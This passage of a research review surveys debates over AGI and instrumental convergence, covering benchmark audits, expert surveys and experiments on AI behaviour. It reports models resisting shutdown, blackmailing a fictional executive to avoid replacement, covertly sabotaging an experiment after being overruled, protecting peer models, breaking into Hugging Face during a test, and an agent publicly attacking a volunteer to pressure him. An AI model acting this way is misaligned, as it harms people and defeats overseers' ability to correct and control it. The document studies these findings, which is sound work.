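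Zador compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, which it achieved by searching further than a person could. In a rough analysis made with Claude's help, he found that the proof had steps from 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other proofs he examined. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from the result, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. This is a loss for mathematics, but it is weaker as an objection to the machine's ability, because a search through every possible argument would never finish, and something had to pick out the promising ones.

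Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to apply them before it outpaced him. The result is therefore evidence about a person and a machine working together, while the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems.

Other AI-written mathematics has had a more mixed reception. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and this led to arguments about how much credit belonged to people (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, in *After Math*). The next month the company released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, and Xena notes that nobody had systematically tested the Lean code that came with the other papers.

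The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, they could spread to much of programming and engineering. But nothing like Lean's kernel exists to check a nurse's decision that a patient can go home.

### Audits and rejected papers

Landgrebe and Smith's best evidence against trusting high scores concerns SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming. It gives a model real problems from public software projects and runs each project's own tests on the solution. The best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that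 models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while bad tests make it look worse. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. An 80% score might therefore come from excellent programming, a good memory or both.

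When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to make memorising harder, was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it. Similar models were scoring above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. That December, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro.

Research without an automatic check is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, these results are what we would expect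 from Chollet's point about checks. The agents could tell whether their code ran, but had no such test of whether their findings were worthwhile.

### Driving and housework

After Musk described the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training (NDTV (2026)).

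Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. No company sells such a car. But Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has given the public driverless rides since 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Its cars are level 4 because they operate only in areas the company has prepared for. LeCun is right about level 5, but his post doesn't tell readers that driverless taxis exist.

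LeCun's comparison with teenagers is also less striking than it looks because, as one person replied, a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun should count those years here, since he counts the same kind of experience when he calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in more data than an LLM.

His argument about robots is stronger. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the machine through chores it hadn't learned. An eight-year-old, by comparison, can clear the table in a house she has never visited. This gap means that AI has not reached "high-level machine intelligence" as the surveys define it, because their definition includes physical work. The gap matters much less for the abilities in Carlsmith's argument, since a machine doesn't need physical skills to hack a bank.

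### What no score can decide

Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They accept that flawed benchmarks don't prove this, because a bad test of an ability is not evidence that the ability is missing. No finite list of successes can refute the claim either, because a sceptic can name another task after each one.

They could still name a result that would change their minds, but they don't. The closest they come is their prediction about tests whose material is hidden from developers and keeps changing. They concede that models already make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist memorisation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, on games that ARC Prize did not publish. Developers knew the format and could practise on similar games, so the rise doesn't refute the prediction, but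 it is the opposite of what the prediction suggests.

Landgrebe and Smith also say they are confident that developers will learn to optimise for any test of reliability in changing conditions. If they are right, the test in their prediction can't exist, and they could attribute any success to optimisation.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that current systems are "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations. This claim is just as hard to test, because no benchmark can include more than a tiny share of the possible situations, and tests of humans have the same limit.

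## What AI behaviour shows about instrumental convergence

An AI system that stops someone from switching it off may be trying to finish its task, like the coffee robot. It might also want to survive for its own sake, have misunderstood its instructions, or be copying robots in science fiction. Only the first explanation is instrumental convergence. Since 2025, researchers have seen LLMs resist shutdown, blackmail people and break into computers, mostly in artificial tests. Few people still doubt that such behaviour occurs, but there is disagreement about whether the LLMs acted this way to complete a task, and whether the behaviour could grow into what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

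### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. According to David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when not told to allow shutdown.

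This is less surprising given that Palisade had told the models to solve the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. When Palisade also told them in the user's message to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when Palisade added that the models should shut down even if the task was unfinished, but it fell to 2% when Palisade specified that this instruction took priority over every other.

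Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result, in which the strictest wording raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. The results may differ because Palisade put the instruction in the user's message in some tests and in the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) in others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind blamed ambiguous instructions. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate shutdown as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% with one. It complied every time when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply. It also complied every time when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clarified instructions worked equally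 well on o3 and o4-mini.

In another version, the shutdown message arrived after the model had finished its task, and all three models always complied. This result is the most informative, because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it, while one that needed to keep running only to finish its maths would have no reason left. LeCun made the same point about the coffee robot in 2019. The result therefore counts against an innate survival drive, but it is what we would expect if the models were trying to stay on as a means to finishing the task.

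The setup was ambiguous. Among the runs where Gemini had not been told to allow shutdown and failed to comply, a third included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the researchers told it to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but the share of failures with such reasoning rose to 89%. But a model that is unsure which instruction takes priority still has to recognise that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, so the explanations from ambiguity and from instrumental reasoning are compatible.

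Palisade answered that neither ambiguity nor a survival drive could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to prioritise finishing tasks over following instructions, but said this needed more research. Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, expects models to have a survival drive by default because surviving helps with many goals.

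The practical disagreement is about how much a clear instruction achieves. If one sentence in plain English can reliably stop a model from resisting shutdown, the problem looks manageable. But that sentence covers only shutdown, and a long task may offer many other harmful shortcuts that nobody has thought to forbid. BlueDot Impact's one-week replication of these tests left open whether resistance would return under greater pressure, even with clear instructions. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could also still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

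### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models from several developers managed email for fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, in up to 96% of runs according to Palat (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Fortune (2026) reports that models from more than one company also leaked secrets to competitors, in some cases after the researchers had told them not to do such things.

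The scenario was highly artificial. The executive did not exist, the researchers had told the model to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions, and the same inbox contained both a threat to the model and material for blackmail. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour when customers used Claude.

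It is also unclear how much of the blackmail was instrumental. In one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have exactly the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cares only about achieving a goal has no reason to fight a better successor that will pursue the same goal. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about their successor, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist replacement. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical.

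Anthropic later proposed a different explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it did not prepare the model to act by itself with tools such as email. In this account, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI systems in the fiction in its training data.

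Their best evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario was not called Claude. Misconduct is just as useful to an AI with a different name, so its usefulness can't explain the difference. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This supports LeCun's complaint that LLMs imitate what they read. An imitated threat can frighten its victim as much as a reasoned one, but developers can address the cause by changing what the model is trained on.

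The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail people in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such scores. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, and its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3%.

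Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without those scenarios. A model can therefore learn to pass a test and still have the wider tendency it is meant to detect.

### Newer models and other people's experiments

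In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one simulation, the model acted as a research agent whose managers had overruled its objection to an experiment on another AI system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed any interference in 200 runs, though many openly stopped or altered the experiment without permission.

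This is more worrying than the shutdown tests because Gemini used deception for an aim that its users had rejected, while the models in those tests were trying to finish work that a user had given them. In one run, Gemini reasoned that its managers would restart the experiment if it resisted openly, so it acted in secret. It was reasoning about how to get round human control, even though its aim was only to stop one experiment.

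The numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether its suspicion affected concealment.

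Some models also protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes cases in which models interfered with another system's shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Instrumental convergence does not readily explain this, because keeping another system running rarely helps a model with its own task. The models may have learned from human writing to be loyal to their own kind or to treat shutdown as a harm, either of which would be an unintended final goal.

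### Convergent reasoning during training

Reinforcement learning that teaches models to get results might also teach them to seek power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

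Researchers used InstrumentalEval, a 2025 set of 76 written tasks about behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking and deception. In one task, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must say what it would do, including anything that people might not notice. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed convergent reasoning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers as a check.

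| Stage of training | Answers with convergent reasoning, out of 76 | Rate | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Step 800 of reinforcement learning | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

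Over half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final rate was less than half the starting rate. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the first and last stages. These results count against the claim that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are also what we might expect from this kind of training, since acquiring resources doesn't help a model solve an equation.

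The peak is much less certain than the final fall. At step 200 the judges agreed on 55.3% of answers, and judges choosing at random would agree on about 50%. For the fall, 13 tasks changed from convergent to not convergent between the first and last stages, and only three changed the other way. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this comparison, but all are below 0.05.

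The study also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason longer, so some of the final model's answers may have ended before it reached a plan. The tasks measure only what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a lower score could mean the model is less inclined to deceive, or only that it is less likely to express such reasoning. They warn against treating the result as evidence that models trained this way are safe.

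### A lesson from research on apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the methods of research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues aims that people don't want, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to be forming sentences. When Terrace studied the videos, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

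Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same mistakes: relying on striking anecdotes, attributing human traits too readily, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The criticism fits the blackmail story, which became famous before anyone knew that changing the AI's name affected the results. It fits the later shutdown research less well, because DeepMind's test of what happens when the task is finished is a controlled comparison that can distinguish between explanations.

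### Break-ins at real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

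Yann LeCun said of the year's incidents, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called the incidents "totally preventable".

He is right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, and METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted freedom or survival for its own sake. But a faulty barrier explains only how the agents could get out, not why they did. OpenAI had asked them to do well in a test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A salesman whose boss tells him to win a contract has not done exactly what she asked if he burgles the client's office to find out how it will judge the bids.

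According to METR, the agents broke in to get information, probably to do better in the test. This is evidence for Goal Pursuit, because agents with a limited task sought access that nobody had offered them. It also suggests that some agents care about how people score them, a motive that Alexander Turner thought training would not usually produce.

LeCun's reading fits some other incidents better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. If a model attacks a real computer that it has mistaken for part of a simulation, the attack reveals little about the model's goals.

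Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search may have missed some, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. The rate of four cases in 481 million isn't a measure of how likely a model is to break in when it can, since most of those transcripts probably gave it no opportunity.

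Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Fortune reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases, about one in 260, in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That category is broad enough to include ordinary mistakes. In a clearer case, a volunteer on a software project rejected an AI agent's contribution. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

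### From resistance to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future systems probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this gives much support to the claim on which the argument for catastrophe depends, that future systems will resist shutdown when they would cause an existential catastrophe if left running.

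He gives four reasons, all about Palisade's study. The models were doing maths, so continuing harmed nobody. It was one study of one task. Once the instructions mentioned shutdown, Grok 4, one of thirteen models, accounted for most of the resistance. DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models DeepMind tested.

The first reason is the most important. Ignoring a request to stop is much less serious when only a maths problem is at stake. Researchers can't run an experiment in which a model really causes a catastrophe, but they could test whether resistance to being stopped falls as the harm to people rises. The blackmail scenario goes a small way towards testing this, and its results are less comforting than Palisade's because the models chose to harm someone. Thorstad mentions that scenario but doesn't examine it in the same detail.

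Thorstad also argues that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on. Thorstad replies that being asked to stop might change how the agent views that outcome.

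Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10 and shutting down at 0, and thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster valued at −500. Carrying on then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so the agent prefers to carry on. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, the expected value falls to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5, and the agent prefers to shut down.

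As with Russell's uncertain robot, this works only if the agent trusts the person who warns it. The agent must also regard the disaster as bad. An agent that cares only about its work would still have a reason to resist. Thorstad says defenders of the argument for catastrophe must give evidence that future systems will be this indifferent to people. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but which he is confident won't eat him.

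It is uncertain whether the behaviour will get worse as systems improve. The three models that resisted most in Palisade's basic test were also the most capable, which fits Turner and Tadepalli's warning that weak agents may accept shutdown only because they can't prevent it. But GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely when the user told it to allow shutdown. A more capable model may be better at noticing that shutdown would interrupt its task, but also better at understanding that its user wants it to comply.

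Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had not discovered. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and the report lists reasons for doubt: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

None of the experiments or incidents described here involved a system seeking lasting power over humanity. The models acted to finish a task, avoid replacement, stop an experiment or learn how a test worked. These are much smaller aims, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate in pursuing one. Most tests also last minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence of what a system would do with a goal that took years to achieve.

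How seriously developers should take the evidence depends partly on how much the remedies reduce performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running, so that they choose at random between a short run and a long one. If a delivery robot trained this way could deliver 10 parcels before an early shutdown or 100 by avoiding it, it would choose each option half the time and deliver 55 on average instead of 100. Thorstad calls such a loss a "safety tax". The loss would be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but hard to justify if a clearer instruction would have worked just as well.

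## How many experts hold these views and why they disagree

Very few AI researchers say that AGI is impossible. Far more think that present methods won't produce it, and their estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades. Nobody has counted how many reject instrumental convergence. The closest evidence is a small survey in which about half the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

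### Impossible, distant or already here

Four recent surveys covered AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. The research group AI Impacts collected its latest responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll by the news site Cybernews.

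| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors of papers at six leading AI venues | When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people, 67% of them in academia | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
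| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | Median probability 80%; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | How far away is AGI? | 22.3% said it already exists; 3.9% said it can't be achieved |

Four of the 103 respondents in the Cybernews survey (3.9%) said that AGI can't be achieved. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be from about 1% to 10%. But it is clearly small, and more than five times as many said that AGI already exists.

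The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel left a 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree by 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% includes the chances that AGI is impossible, that it arrives after 2100, and that it arrives but the panel still disagrees about whether it counts. The institute did not ask whether AGI is impossible, but this result implies that the typical expert on the panel thinks it is probably possible. However, multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

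Different definitions may explain much of the gap between "already here" and 2050. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

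AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines could do every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

The direction in which forecasts have moved is more informative than any one date. The estimate from AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five types of forecaster and found that all had brought their estimates forward, although none seemed especially reliable.

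### Doubts about present methods

AAAI's 76% is the best-known figure in support of Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet. In the same survey, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which fits Marcus's view in particular. But AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before most of the progress described in this report. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people.

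In the Cybernews poll 19 months later, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Opinion may have moved, but different people answered different questions, and researchers may disagree about what counts as a fundamental breakthrough.

In the same poll, 66% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. That share and the 52.4% who believe AGI needs a breakthrough add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must hold both views, much as Demis Hassabis does.

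### How good the forecasts have been

Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would be about 6% a year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude appeared about a year later. The panel had been badly divided on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

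In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours on this measure for Claude Mythos Preview. AI also achieved a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts on the subject had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

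These forecasts are all about mathematics and software, where a machine can check its own answers, so they are only weak evidence against predictions that machines able to do every job are a long way off.

### What experts think about machine drives

Severin Field asked about machine drives more directly in the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and also approached about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. About 10% replied. Of the 111 participants, 87 reached the last third of the survey, and only about one in ten worked on AI safety.

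Field based his survey statements on 42 interviews with AI researchers, and used computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue of sceptical arguments to group them. Some of the sceptics in the catalogue said AGI was too far away to take priority over other problems, while others doubted that it was feasible or dangerous. The first objection looks much weaker five years later, because the AI Impacts date of 2042 is only 16 years away and governments plan power stations further ahead than that. Yet 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about".

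On instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

Field found that these answers clustered. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that it could be switched off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected drives to emerge tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These are tendencies rather than separate camps. 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible,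 because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to study it.

The statement about drives is a poor test of instrumental convergence, because someone who rejects it might still accept Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee robot. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on the three claims that David Thorstad distinguishes, so it is unclear how many accept that power is useful to machines but deny that machines will pursue it.

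AI Impacts asked about the end result instead. In its latest survey, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. You can't tell from a figure like 10% which step of the argument a researcher doubts. The researcher could be certain that powerful AI is coming and think it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, or could give powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving and catastrophe a 50% chance if it does.

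Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the previous edition leaned towards alarm. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, and only 10% of those invited answered the latest edition. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried people were three times as likely to respond. In that case, the share who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance would fall from about 40% to about 20%. The same correction would reduce the latest figure from 51% to about 26%, which is still a large minority.

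Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in *FAQ* that the bias is probably much smaller, because the invitation doesn't mention risk, respondents are paid, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 edition finished it. People who choose to come because of the subject give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction was about 50%, against 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023.

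Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't mean the others all consider it very unlikely. A person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. It brought in 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

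Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, so some of this drop had little to do with the debate.

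The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. One of the best was whether the evaluation group now called METR would find that AI systems could operate autonomously, which included resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

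Most of the rest concerned later events. The two groups disagreed about:

- how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for such systems
- how well society would respond.

The first is a version of the doubt about AGI, and the second is close to the doubt about instrumental convergence. People who agreed on both would still disagree about the other two.

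The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore didn't think AI was safe, but they thought that the world changes slowly and that extinction is very hard to bring about. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many large animals, and trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

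In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 25 AI researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that claims about extinction can't be tested, and that scientific claims must be open to disproof (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Participants in the search for cruxes found little that could settle the question by 2030, which partly supports her. But the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is as hard to test as the concerned group's 20%.

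### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field attributes the disagreement to many sceptics not knowing the ideas they reject. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard the name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Yampolskiy had similarly argued that expertise in computer vision doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety, just as being a software developer doesn't automatically make someone an expert in computer security.

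The correlation was −0.23, which means that knowledge of the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry about AI may also lead people to learn the term, because those who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. The correlation therefore doesn't show that experts would become more worried if they learned it.

In a more informative experiment, Field randomly assigned 87 people to read either one of three short warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a short news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, and he found no statistically significant effect. More than a few minutes' reading might have had a larger effect, and with so few people in each of the four groups he could have missed a modest one. But the participants in the 2023 debate spent weeks on the subject and could summarise each other's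 arguments well, and their opinions barely changed either.

Grace's data are also evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

Critics such as Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow do not disagree out of ignorance, since they have studied instrumental convergence in more detail than most people who believe in it. Ignorance may explain why some engineers dismiss the idea after hearing a version that sounds like *The Terminator*. If so, their dismissal is poor evidence against it, but agreement from someone who has read only the arguments in favour is also poor evidence for it.

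### Two communities

AAAI's report gives a historical reason for the division. Funding and respect for AI collapsed several times, in periods known as "winters", after researchers had promised too much. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the distant future, and some in machine learning even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom speculated about it instead. A separate group of researchers studied immediate harms such as discrimination, and some of them distrusted talk of extinction.

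This history helps explain why experts can disagree about a thesis that each side finds obvious. AAAI's chapter on safety states that self-preservation and resource acquisition are "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective. This claim is much stronger than anything Turner's theorems prove, and the philosophers who have examined the thesis would not accept it.

People also take cues from those around them. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Following peers can be sensible, because a respected colleague's change of mind may reflect new evidence. But if everyone waits for their colleagues, a community can be slow to correct a mistake.

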